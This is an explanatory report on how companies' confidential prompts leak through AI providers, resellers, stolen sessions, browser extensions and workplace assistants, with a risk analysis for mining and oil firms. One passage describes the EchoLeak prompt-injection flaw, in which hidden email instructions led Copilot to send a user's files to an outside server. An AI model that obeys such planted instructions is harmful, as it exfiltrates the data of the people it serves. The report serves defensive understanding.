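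The API is a product for businesses, so business prompts were at risk while their entries stayed in the cache. The researchers showed that the clue existed but did not recover any real customer's text. After the researchers reported it, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI now keeps a separate prompt cache for each organisation.

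## Leaks through the companies that run and resell models

The company that an employee's software contacts often passes the prompt on to other companies. The employee may never have heard of them, and their employer may have no contract with them. In the autumn of 2026, a breach at the inference provider Fireworks AI and an experiment by the security company Dragos showed how text can leak from these companies.

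### The companies behind one request

Suppose the mining company's buyer uses a contract-review program from a small software vendor. One request could pass through five companies:

- The software vendor adds its own instructions to the contract and the buyer's question, and sends the prompt.
- A router chooses where the prompt goes next. OpenRouter offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers, and customers can ask for the cheapest or the fastest, as Rašić explains in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (2026).
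- A reseller accepts the request at its own price and forwards it to a provider whose capacity it has bought.
- An inference provider runs the model.
- A cloud host owns the computers that the inference provider rents.

Many requests take a shorter path. A firm that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, for instance, avoids the router and the reseller.

Encryption protects the prompt only while it travels between companies. A router has to decrypt each request to find the model's name, which the usual interfaces put in the same message as the prompt. The router then encrypts the message again for the next company, which also decrypts it. Each of these companies can see the full prompt and answer, as the anoni.net community notes in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The cloud host doesn't need to open the message, but its machines hold the readable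 text in memory while the model processes it.

Keeping a copy can take no more than switching on request logging. The buyer gets the same answer either way.

A contract generally binds only the companies that signed it. If the inference provider copies the supply contract, the mining company's claim is normally against the software vendor, which must then pursue its own supplier. Careful vendors write the same restrictions into their agreements with suppliers. For personal data, the GDPR requires this and keeps the first supplier liable for the others' failures, but no such general rule protects an ore-grade estimate. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out that customers may have neither the bargaining power nor the technical visibility to check companies further up the chain. Each supplier can also reasonably argue that it is only one of several companies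 involved.

Zero data retention is a promise to keep neither the prompt nor the answer. The customer's setting binds the company that receives it, but it works at the next company only if the first one passes it on and the next one obeys it.

If each of the five companies had an independent 1% chance of exposing a prompt, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 4.9%. Real risks are correlated, since two inference providers may rent machines from the same cloud host, and one intrusion there could expose both providers' prompts.

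A router can also send a single document to many companies. If it sends each turn of the buyer's 20-turn conversation to one of five providers at random, an intruder at any one of them has about a 99% chance of getting the contract. If the vendor picked one provider at random and used it for the whole conversation, the chance would be 20%.

### Fireworks and Notion

Fireworks ran open-weight models for Notion's product and classified chats for Insights, a Notion feature that shows customers how they use AI. The stolen transcripts came from Insights, so Notion had sent these chats to Fireworks to produce statistics, regardless of which model had answered the employees.

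Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. According to Greig, investigators found that a well-known criminal group seeking money had taken account and billing information. The group also took "secrets", the keys and tokens that let people or programs into a system.

Later that month, criminals attacked the cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Through that company, they ran their own program on the machines, which led to the loss of more customer data. They gained access to invoices, payment histories, internal data and datasets. Because they reached datasets, this intrusion is the more likely source of Notion's chats, although the public accounts don't confirm this. If so, the chats leaked through a company three steps from the customer, who used Notion, which used Fireworks, which used the cloud host.

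The dates below come from Greig and from the timeline that Notion revised on 12 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first intrusion |
| 23 October | Criminals attack the cloud company that hosts Fireworks' development machines |
| 24 October | The attackers reach the machines through the cloud company |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of data; Notion finds only synthetic test data in it |
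| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers may have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final dataset, in which Notion finds customers' chats |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

Notion therefore had reason to believe for four days that its customers were unaffected. Its deletion came 11 days after the second intrusion and could not remove copies the thieves already had. Customers found out 16 days after that intrusion, and a password pasted into a chat could have worked that whole time.

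Notion says fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. That figure is a poor measure of how much text the thieves took, because a workspace can belong to one person or to a large company. The transcripts included anything an employee had typed or pasted, along with the AI's answers, but not tool results, which are the material the AI fetched from other systems while composing an answer.

Most of the transcripts had no label showing whose they were, but Notion could still offer affected customers their own data to review. It presumably matched the text against its records, which the thieves did not have.

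According to Cornelißen's account of the theft, Notion also found that Fireworks had kept data despite an agreement not to. The revised bulletin does not mention the agreement. Notion had data to delete on 4 November, which fits the claim, though some of that data, such as the test material, may have been there on purpose. Either way, Notion's customers could not have discovered the copies themselves.

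Fireworks described the breaches as part of a wider series of attacks that Google's security teams call "LLMjacking". Criminals hijack a company's access to language models and use it or resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. These criminals mainly want computing power, but once they break in they can also copy the documents.

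### How Dragos traced leaks

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos and creator of the widely used hacking tool Metasploit, published the results of a Dragos experiment on 19 November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained canary tokens, unique secrets whose only purpose is to reveal that someone has read them. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the tokens included web links, hostnames, passwords and keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud, AWS.

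The AWS keys worked, but the accounts behind them were empty and recorded everything a visitor did. The method had four steps:

1. Dragos created a secret that existed nowhere else and recorded the prompt, model, router and privacy setting it would use.
2. It sent the secret in a single request.
3. It watched for anyone who opened the link, looked up the hostname or tried the key.
4. When someone did, it matched the secret to the request that had carried it.

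A match identifies the request, but any company on its route could have leaked it, so the next step is to compare routes. If secrets sent to provider X leak no matter which of two routers carries them, while secrets sent to provider Y through the same routers never leak, the leak is probably at X.

Routers do not always disclose the whole route, so Dragos also built what Moore called "something like traceroute for AI inference", after the standard program that lists the machines between two computers. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains the method. Each request contained a link to an image on Dragos' server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and when it did so. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps the error it receives from the next company in its own message, so Dragos could work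 out the order of the companies from the layers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

### Three compromised providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them.

The largest leak involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Dragos put each key in exactly one request, and the attackers took every request from those windows. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems.

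KBY Technologies adds that copying at this point would probably happen before the provider applied any retention setting. No provider has publicly confirmed the cause, but this interpretation fits the rejected requests well. Some of the requests stolen at the other two providers carried the zero-retention setting, and Moore wrote that such a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

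The attackers tested some keys within hours. Once inside the AWS accounts, they listed storage folders and searched for more credentials. They also tried to switch on AI models in Amazon Bedrock, create new keys for it and add users of their own so that they could return. They made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Their attempts to get into Bedrock suggest that they wanted to use models or resell access to them, like the LLMjacking groups.

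A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers almost at once, which suggests that one attacker broke into both. A firm that splits its prompts between two providers therefore can't assume that their risks are independent. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that on 1 November this attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, to check whether the stolen keys still worked.

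The providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the planted ones, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the real ones too. This seems right for the October windows, because the attackers copied every planted request and had no obvious way to tell planted requests from real ones.

### Sellers who read what they resell

Prompts have also leaked without a break-in. Dragos found sellers on an open marketplace for model access who had turned on request logging and were collecting customers' prompts. The marketplace sends requests to the seller with the lowest price.

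Price competition helps sellers who profit from reading prompts. An honest seller that spends *c* on answering a request must charge at least *c* to break even. A seller who can make *v* from reading the prompt can charge as little as *c* − *v*. If answering costs one cent and the prompt is worth a fifth of a cent, the seller who reads it can undercut the honest one by 20%. Software that always chooses the cheapest offer will then send the request to the seller who reads it.

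The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand, trying to gain full control of the servers mentioned in the prompts. The same Mac later tested several of the AWS keys.

Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. While it continued, a software vendor could have deliberately avoided the marketplace and still had its customers' contracts read by a stranger in France.

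Dragos did not name the router or the marketplace, or say that the marketplace belonged to OpenRouter. Dragos also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (roughly 750 English words) to every prompt, which shows that a reseller can alter a request as well as copy it.

### Links opened from prompts marked for no storage

A Chinese AI lab fetched the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two thirds. Prompts sent to American hosting providers that resell the lab's models triggered the same scraper. A firm might choose an American host to keep its text away from a Chinese lab, but this doesn't work if the host passes the request to the lab.

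Moore's post did not name the lab. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), Reuters reported on 26 November that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company that exposed confidential data from users who had opted out of storage. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) reports that the people or systems that opened the links have not been identified.

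Opening a link is weaker evidence of a leak than using a key. Security software opens links automatically to check for malicious sites, and a model with a browsing tool may open one to answer the question. But timing can rule out some innocent explanations. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that test links sent to MiniMax's models were opened 40 to 130 hours later, which means the links had been stored somewhere.

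On 24 November, MiniMax explained that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. Some of these requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said that the system recorded only web addresses and internet addresses. The company found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links. It switched the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved links.

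This would account for most of the fetching, but another incident is harder to explain. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and so concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

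The conclusion goes slightly too far, because if MiniMax was the provider, its security logs could have supplied the full link without the rest of the prompt. The person may have been an employee looking into Dragos' complaint, which would explain the rush of visitors. But somebody still had the complete link 24 days later, and a link alone can do damage because many firms share documents through private links that anyone with the address can open.

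Dragos also recorded a program on another cloud trying to download private code repositories mentioned in its prompts. Dragos saw this only with the same lab's models.

Companies that resell MiniMax's models had to warn their own customers. Novita published a privacy notice about MiniMax requests on its platform. Atlas Cloud advised anyone who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash there to treat any secret in those requests as exposed, and to search their prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links. This advice is much more cautious than MiniMax's account, in which only the links left the prompts. Customers who can't inspect either company's logs are safer following Atlas Cloud's advice.

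### OpenRouter and Together

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it also withdrew zero-retention eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for a particular model. Dragos had flagged some of these providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of confirmed leaks. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

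Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the providers, so the three that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found compromised. OpenRouter could, for example, have removed one for ignoring a privacy setting.

OpenRouter now requires assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint. It is adapting Dragos' method for continuous testing, and it is checking network routes to find providers that forward requests to third parties. Before these checks, the zero-retention label had evidently depended largely on providers' own declarations.

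Rašić called the setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and argued that the system had worked as designed but providers had broken their promises. That explanation fits the marketplace sellers and the fetched links fairly well, but three of the providers had been broken into, and intruders could have taken the text even from a provider that intended to keep its promise.

OpenRouter's data settings are easy to misread. By default, OpenRouter can send API requests to providers that may store data. Switching off training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. To exclude those too, the customer has to refuse data collection or require zero retention, which are separate settings.

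OpenRouter's list of providers' security notices also includes one from Together AI, another inference provider. The notice's title describes "prompt leakage for requests in June and July of 2026". Dragos began its test in July, so the affected period started before the test could have detected anything. Being on the list does not show that Together was one of the three compromised providers. The list also includes Phala, which sells better-protected processing. OpenRouter noted that some affected providers had published nothing, so customers who relied only on public notices would have missed some incidents.

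### How far the findings apply

Dragos sells security products, including to mining and oil and gas companies, so it benefits from alarming results. It also didn't name most of the companies, so outsiders can't easily check its claims. The general picture is still reasonably well supported, because OpenRouter worked with the researchers and acted on their findings, even though this did its reputation some harm, and MiniMax admitted visiting links from zero-retention requests. However, the details of the three break-ins still come almost entirely from Dragos.

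The experiment does not give a leak rate. Dividing the couple of hundred keys from the largest breach by two million prompts gives 0.01%, but a customer can't use that figure to estimate its own risk. During the October windows, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to that provider, while a firm using another provider on the same days was not exposed to that theft. Dragos also chose which services to test and how many prompts to send to each, so different choices would have produced a different average.

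Some thefts would not have shown up. If someone copies a share *c* of prompts and then uses a share *u* of the secrets in them, Dragos sees only

*r* = *c* × *u*.

If a thief copies 10% of prompts but tries only one key in 50, the experiment detects the theft in 0.2% of prompts. A competitor looking for tender prices would have no reason to try the keys, and would leave no trace if they also avoided the links. The experiment is best at catching criminals who want computing accounts, and they made up most of those it caught.

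A provider that sets off no alarms may therefore still be leaking. When none of *n* independent tests produces a result, the true rate can usually be put below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is 0.03% for 10,000 prompts. But that limit covers only prompts that someone both copied and used, and it assumes that the risk is the same for every request. The largest theft took place in a few short windows, so 10,000 prompts sent in September would not have detected it.

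The findings apply least to a firm that has a direct enterprise contract with one of the largest AI companies. Much of the trouble Dragos found was at resellers, at smaller hosts and on routes with undisclosed companies, all of which a firm with such a contract can avoid. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, describes the compromised companies as AI hosting companies, and nothing published identifies any of them as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Dragos thinks text is least exposed when it is sent directly to the company that provides the service, although it could still leak through a breach or a data-sharing agreement.

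Even when accessed directly, one large American provider kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search feature. Search services have ordinary reasons to revisit web pages, so the visits don't prove that a person read the prompt. But the provider had kept the link, which matters to a firm that pastes links to private documents into its questions.

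## Leaks that begin inside the company

A firm can buy directly from a large provider, under a good contract, and still leak text through its employees, their computers or its own file permissions.

### Samsung in 2023

In March 2023, Samsung lifted a ban on ChatGPT that it had imposed for fear of leaks. Within about three weeks, three employees in its semiconductor business had entered confidential material into it, according to APH Networks' *Samsung Software Engineers Busted for Pasting Proprietary Code Into ChatGPT*. One pasted faulty source code and asked for a fix. PC Gamer's *Samsung's chip boffins couldn't help but tell ChatGPT their secrets* describes the code as part of a program for downloading measurement data from a chip plant. Another asked ChatGPT to improve the code for a different piece of equipment, and the third asked it to turn a record of a meeting into minutes.

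Press accounts do not explain how Samsung found out about the leak. It was also unclear whether any other ChatGPT user had seen the material, according to Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*.

Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 English words. That would stop someone from pasting a whole program at once, but not a password or a production figure. In May it threatened to dismiss employees who broke its security rules, Fortune (2023) reported. The company worried that it could not tell where outside servers kept its data or how to delete it, according to TechRadar's *Samsung bans ChatGPT use after employee leak*.

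KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* reports that Samsung banned chatbots at work in its DX division, which makes phones and appliances, and told staff there not to enter work information at home either. The chip division, where the leaks had happened, only cut back its use of chatbots.

Samsung called the ban temporary and said it was developing its own tool for translation, summaries and programming. In November 2023 it presented Gauss, a family of in-house models for such tasks.

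### How much AI use is unapproved

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI services that their employer has not approved. Much of the recent data on it comes from companies that sell software to control it and therefore benefit when the problem looks large.

Netskope sells software that inspects employees' internet traffic and blocks what the employer forbids. Its figures come from its customers' traffic between October 2024 and October 2025, so they reflect observed behavior rather than self-reports. The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. At the end of that period, 9% used both.

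This is less of an improvement than it appears, because the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. For every 100 users at the start, 78 used personal accounts. A year later there were about 300 users, and 47% of them, or about 141, used personal accounts. The number of people using personal accounts therefore rose by roughly 80%, though this is only an estimate because Netskope's averages cover organisations of very different sizes.

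The average organisation also recorded 223 cases a month in which employees broke company rules by sending data to AI services, twice as many as a year earlier. Source code made up 42% of these violations, regulated data such as health and financial records 32%, and intellectual property 16%. Prompts grew sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two thirds. Netskope suspects that many violations went undetected, since half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for AI. The rate may also have fallen because employees were using AI for more harmless tasks. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

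Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai bought. LayerX counted conversations, whereas Netskope counted people, and found that 47.1% took place under personal identities. Among conversations under a company email address, 14.4% ran on personal plans, which an employer would miss if it looked only at email addresses. Together, the two groups make up 54.7% of workplace conversations (47.1% + 14.4% × 52.9%).

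Akamai's claim that providers used the text from those personal plans for training is too broad, because users can opt out. However, their employer cannot control whether they do.

LayerX also found that the average user had 36 conversations, while the top 5% had at least 144 each. A firm might therefore reduce its exposure more by helping its heaviest users than by sending everyone the same warning. Expertise doesn't guarantee caution either. Akamai recalls reports in early 2026 that a US official had put internal documents from CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency, into a public AI tool.

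BlackFog, another security vendor, surveyed security leaders instead of measuring traffic. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI*, reports that 47% had had sensitive data exposed through an AI tool, and that 77% of those incidents involved a tool the company had approved. Firms notice incidents more easily in tools they manage, so the 77% probably overstates the approved tools' share. Only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so the 47% is partly guesswork.

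The traffic data is better evidence than the survey, but it covers only firms that bought monitoring software. It would also miss an engineer who photographs a drawing and uploads it from a private phone.

### Stolen accounts

Someone who gets into an employee's chat account can read every conversation saved there, sometimes going back years.

Criminals often gain access with an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and other secrets from an infected computer. Okta, which sells login-management software, describes a computer in Israel whose owner had downloaded a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV. The stolen files included data from a ChatGPT session.

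An open session can be more useful to a thief than a password:

1. The employee logs in with a password and a second check, such as a code sent to a phone.
2. The website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data showing that the login succeeded.
3. The browser stores the token and sends it with each later request, so the employee does not have to log in again.
4. The malware copies the token, and the website may then accept the thief as the employee.

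The second check does not help, because the employee has already passed it. Changing the password does not always end the session, and malware still on the computer can steal the new password too.

In August 2026, criminals released stolen data from 5,871 infected computers for free on Telegram. Okta examined the data and found Anthropic login tokens on 404 of the computers, about 7%. Of the 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 had not expired. Okta concludes that most of the computers held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google logins, which also open Gmail and other services. Even an unexpired token may fail if the employer has cancelled the session or accepts connections only from its own network.

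In September 2026, news sites reported on the AI Identity Exposure Report 2026 by SOCRadar, a company that sells threat monitoring. SOCRadar searched more than a million stolen records connected with AI services in infostealer logs and found logins linked to over 80,000 corporate domains, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*. This does not mean that criminals broke into 80,000 companies, since the records can include work accounts that employees used on infected home computers, as Fischer (2026) points out in *Hackers agora miram roubo de contas de IA para acessar dados sensíveis*.

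SOCRadar then looked more closely at 482 large companies in 36 countries and found 5,434 records linked to about 1,500 work email addresses, or around three addresses per company. That is a tiny share of a large firm's workforce, but even one account could expose confidential plans if its owner is negotiating a takeover. For 295 of the companies, some of the records were less than 90 days old.

About 90% of the records in this sample involved OpenAI's services. SOCRadar attributes this to ChatGPT's popularity and to shadow AI, not to a proven weakness in the product. In the energy sector, 93% of the affected companies had exposed logins for language-model platforms. SOCRadar chose the 482 companies itself, so neither percentage measures how common such thefts are among firms in general.

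Other counts are hard to compare with this one. IT Brew (2026) reported that IBM found 300,000 stolen ChatGPT credentials, while SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) counted 3.1 million records tied to OpenAI in data from 2025. The same login can appear in several records, as it evidently did in the sample of 482 companies, so a larger count does not necessarily mean more victims.

Like the LLMjacking groups, these thieves may care more about free computing than about conversations. In late August 2026, Anthropic warned that criminals were using customers' paid allowances through stolen Claude sessions, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026). Anthropic cancelled the stolen sessions, removed saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. SOCRadar's *Anthropic Links Claude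 Session Theft to Infostealer Malware* (2026) describes no breach of Anthropic's own systems. But a thief with a working session can generally open saved chats, and may reach any mailbox or cloud storage the employee has connected.

Malicious browser extensions can copy chats without stealing a login. Microsoft investigated extensions that collected conversations from services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The extensions had about 900,000 installations, and Microsoft detected their activity in more than 20,000 organisations. Zero data retention would not have prevented this, because the extensions took the text from the employee's browser.

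### Assistants with access to company files

A workplace assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on any email or document its user is allowed to open. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* notes that Copilot's value depends on this broad access.

Permissions in large firms are often too broad. Suppose a manager at the mining company shares a folder with all staff before a meeting and later saves a redundancy plan in it. Nobody notices for years because nobody knows where to look. Then an employee asks the assistant what is planned for their site, and it summarises the redundancy plan because the manager had mistakenly given all staff permission to read it.

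Firms can reduce this risk by correcting permissions and labelling sensitive items. Microsoft lets administrators create data loss prevention (DLP) policies that stop Copilot from using the content of items with chosen labels, such as "Highly Confidential". Microsoft says an excluded item can still appear in the answer's citations. Its file name could therefore reveal sensitive information.

This control failed in early 2026, when a code error let Copilot Chat use emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they had confidential labels and a policy should have excluded them. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

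According to GMX, Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that it had deployed a fix worldwide. The first claim is plausible because users had written the affected emails themselves, so the fault is poor evidence that employees could read each other's mail. The fault matters more to a firm that used labels to keep certain text away from the model altogether, perhaps because it had promised a partner to do so. A saved summary could also have become another copy of the confidential text.

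Microsoft's public notices did not disclose how many customers or emails the fault affected, or when it began, as TechInformed reported.

Permissions alone cannot stop prompt injection, the technique Check Point used to reach Gmail through ChatGPT. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question from the employee, it could follow the instructions and send information from the employee's other files to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything.

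Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. But language models still do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a document. This kind of leak can happen when an assistant can read private files, read text from strangers, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents it, but often makes the assistant less useful.

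### Bans and approved tools

Samsung was one of several large companies that restricted chatbots in 2023. Fortune also named Apple, Amazon, JPMorgan and Bank of America. The three leaks soon after Samsung lifted its first ban suggest that the ban had been preventing leaks. But employees who used ChatGPT during the ban had good reason to hide it, so the lack of known leaks from that period is weak evidence that the ban worked.

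Netskope calls its customers' blocks on unwanted AI apps "very effective". The number of AI apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the average organisation went from using six to using eight. "Very effective" is a generous reading of these figures, because most new apps would have attracted few users at any one firm anyway. The average organisation in the data was actively blocking only 10 apps, so the result mainly concerns firms that forbid some services and allow others, and does not show how well a complete ban would work.

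There is better evidence that approved tools draw people away from personal accounts. In Netskope's data, the share of users with personal accounts fell as more users received managed ones, and Okta credits enterprise versions with bringing hidden use into official channels. This is only a correlation, and firms that bought accounts for their staff may have tightened their rules at the same time. A growing group uses both kinds of account, which suggests that some approved tools lack features or convenience that employees want.

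Whether a complete ban reduces exposure depends on how many people ignore it. Let *f* be the share of AI use that continues on personal accounts under a ban, and *r* the number of times riskier a prompt is there than in an approved tool. If the approved tool would carry the same total use, the ban reduces exposure only when

*f* × *r* < 1.

If a quarter of use continues on personal accounts, the ban helps only if those accounts are less than four times as risky as an approved tool. They could well exceed that threshold at a firm whose staff use infected home computers and consumer services whose terms allow training on their data. But an approved tool usually increases use, and employees may trust it with documents they would never have pasted into a personal account.

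For most firms, the evidence favours providing an approved tool and blocking unwanted services. They would still need limits on what employees enter, because many of the exposures in BlackFog's survey involved approved tools. In that survey, 35% of security leaders said their firm had a written rule about what staff must not put in a prompt but no technical means of enforcing it.

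## Why mining, oil and gas and other data-sensitive firms have delayed

A company that approves an AI tool still has to decide which documents employees may put into it. This is harder for mining and oil companies than for most, because much of what they own is geological knowledge that is slow and expensive to acquire. In a seismic survey, a crew sends sound waves into the ground and records the echoes, which geophysicists use to map the buried layers. Crews then drill for samples, a laboratory tests them, and engineers use the combined results to estimate how much the company could extract at a profit.

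### What a resource company could lose

In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found exceptionally rich copper and zinc. It did not own all the surrounding land, so it stopped drilling, kept the result secret and spent the next few months buying more. It announced the discovery in April 1964. In 1968, a US appeals court ruled against insiders who had bought shares before the announcement, but it accepted that the company had a good business reason to delay. If a neighbouring landowner had read the drill log that December, the company would have paid far more for the land or lost some of it.

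Other kinds of data are valuable to different people and for different lengths of time.

| Information | Who could profit from it | When secrecy usually stops mattering |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic surveys | Rivals deciding where to explore | After years or decades, or when a regulator publishes the data |
| Drill results | Landowners, rival explorers and share traders | When the company announces them, if it already controls the land |
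| Detailed reserve estimates and mine plans | Potential buyers of the company, and governments negotiating royalties | Often not until the mine closes |
| Bids for licences and contracts | Rival bidders | When the bidding closes |
| Joint-venture data | Partners' competitors | When the agreement allows disclosure |
| Takeover plans and unpublished production figures | Share traders and rival buyers | When the company announces them |

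Suppose an oil company thinks an exploration licence is worth $100 million and plans a sealed bid of $70 million. A rival that values the licence at $90 million plans to bid $60 million, but if it learns the first company's figure, it can win with $71 million. The first company then loses the $30 million it expected to gain. It will probably never find out why it lost, since an honest bid of the same size could easily have beaten it.

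A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it cannot undo a leak that shows a rival where an ore body is. A court may order the rival to stop using stolen data, but the company first has to prove the theft. That is hard because a rival that buys the neighbouring land can usually cite its own surveys.

Secrecy matters less once a company holds the mining rights to its land. In 2000 the Canadian miner Goldcorp put the geological data for its Red Lake property online and offered $575,000 in prizes for advice on where to drill. Contestants proposed more than 100 targets, many of which contained gold. Goldcorp already held the mining rights, so nobody who read the data could take the gold. A company with such rights might reasonably send old drill logs to a hosted model but withhold data about land it still hopes to buy.

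### What partners, governments and stock exchanges require

Oil companies often share the cost of a field through a joint venture, which one of them operates. The agreements generally require each partner to keep the venture's data confidential, but allow disclosure to recipients such as lenders and contractors who accept the same duty. An AI provider may qualify as a contractor, but it is less clear that the provider's suppliers do. Many current agreements predate hosted language models, so an operator that uploads a partner's well data is relying on its own interpretation of the confidentiality clause.

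Oil companies also use seismic data that they don't own. Specialist firms carry out surveys at their own expense and license copies to many customers, on terms that restrict who else may see the data. A licence might let a contractor process the data without making clear whether an AI provider may, or whether anyone may train a model on it.

Host governments also have claims on this data. Brazil's petroleum law treats technical data about the country's sedimentary basins as part of the nation's petroleum resources, and some governments require permission before a company takes such data abroad. For companies under these rules, the country where a provider stores text may matter as much as how long the provider keeps it. Other governments limit how long data can stay secret. Norway releases much of the raw data from wells after two years, which makes a leak of older data less serious.

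Stock-exchange rules can turn a leak into an immediate legal problem. The Australian exchange, where many miners list their shares, requires companies to announce information at once if it would have a material effect on the share price. They may hold some of it back, for instance during a negotiation, but only while it stays confidential. If draft drill results leaked from an AI provider, a miner might have to publish them before its geologists had finished checking them.

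The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation also lets companies delay an announcement only if they can keep the information confidential. Companies must list the people with access to that information, including outsiders working on their behalf. Neither set of rules forbids hosted models, and a provider with a duty of confidentiality is in much the same position as a company that hosts documents for a takeover. But the company needs to know who at the provider can read the text, which is difficult when the provider uses its own suppliers.

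Banks, law firms and hospitals have similar duties, but more of those duties come from written rules that providers have learned to meet. An American hospital can send patient records to a supplier that signs a standard type of agreement under the health privacy law HIPAA. Banks follow their regulators' rules on outsourcing. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter.

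Defence contractors face the strictest limits. US rules require any cloud company that stores certain military information for them to meet a federal security standard. Export rules allow contractors to store some technical data abroad if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but the text has to be decrypted before a hosted model can answer a question about it. Mining companies have no equivalent standard for ore-grade estimates, so they have to negotiate what is acceptable with each partner.

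### The decision as arithmetic

Let *B* be the yearly benefit of using a hosted model, *p* the yearly chance that using it causes a damaging leak, *L* the loss from that leak and *C* the yearly cost of safeguards. On average, adoption pays if

*B* > *p* × *L* + *C*.

Suppose a mining company would gain $2 million a year from using a hosted language model, but would lose $200 million if its exploration data leaked to a rival. Without safeguards, it would break even if the chance of a leak were 1% a year. Safeguards costing $500,000 a year would be worth buying if they reduced that chance by more than 0.25 percentage points.

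The benefit is hard to measure. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* estimates from a survey of American workers that generative AI saved 0.7% of working hours in mining, oil and gas in the second quarter of 2026. That is worth about $2 million a year to a company with a payroll of $300 million. The estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was 4.4%, worth about $13 million, which would raise the break-even chance to 6.6%. The true saving is unlikely to have changed that much in nine months, so the difference probably reflects a small sample. The estimates also leave out any extra ore or oil that a model helps the company find.

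The chance *p* is lower than the chance that someone steals the text, because most thieves have no use for a geological map. The thieves who revealed themselves in the Dragos experiment mostly wanted computing accounts. If the yearly chance of theft is 5% but only one thief in ten would sell the data or use it against the company, *p* is 0.5% and adoption is worthwhile.

Only the risk that adoption adds counts against it, because some employees would paste company data into personal accounts even under a ban. If that created a 0.4% yearly chance of a damaging leak, and an approved tool would create a 1.2% chance, adoption would add 0.8 percentage points. The added risk would cost an average of $1.6 million a year, which is still less than the $2 million benefit.

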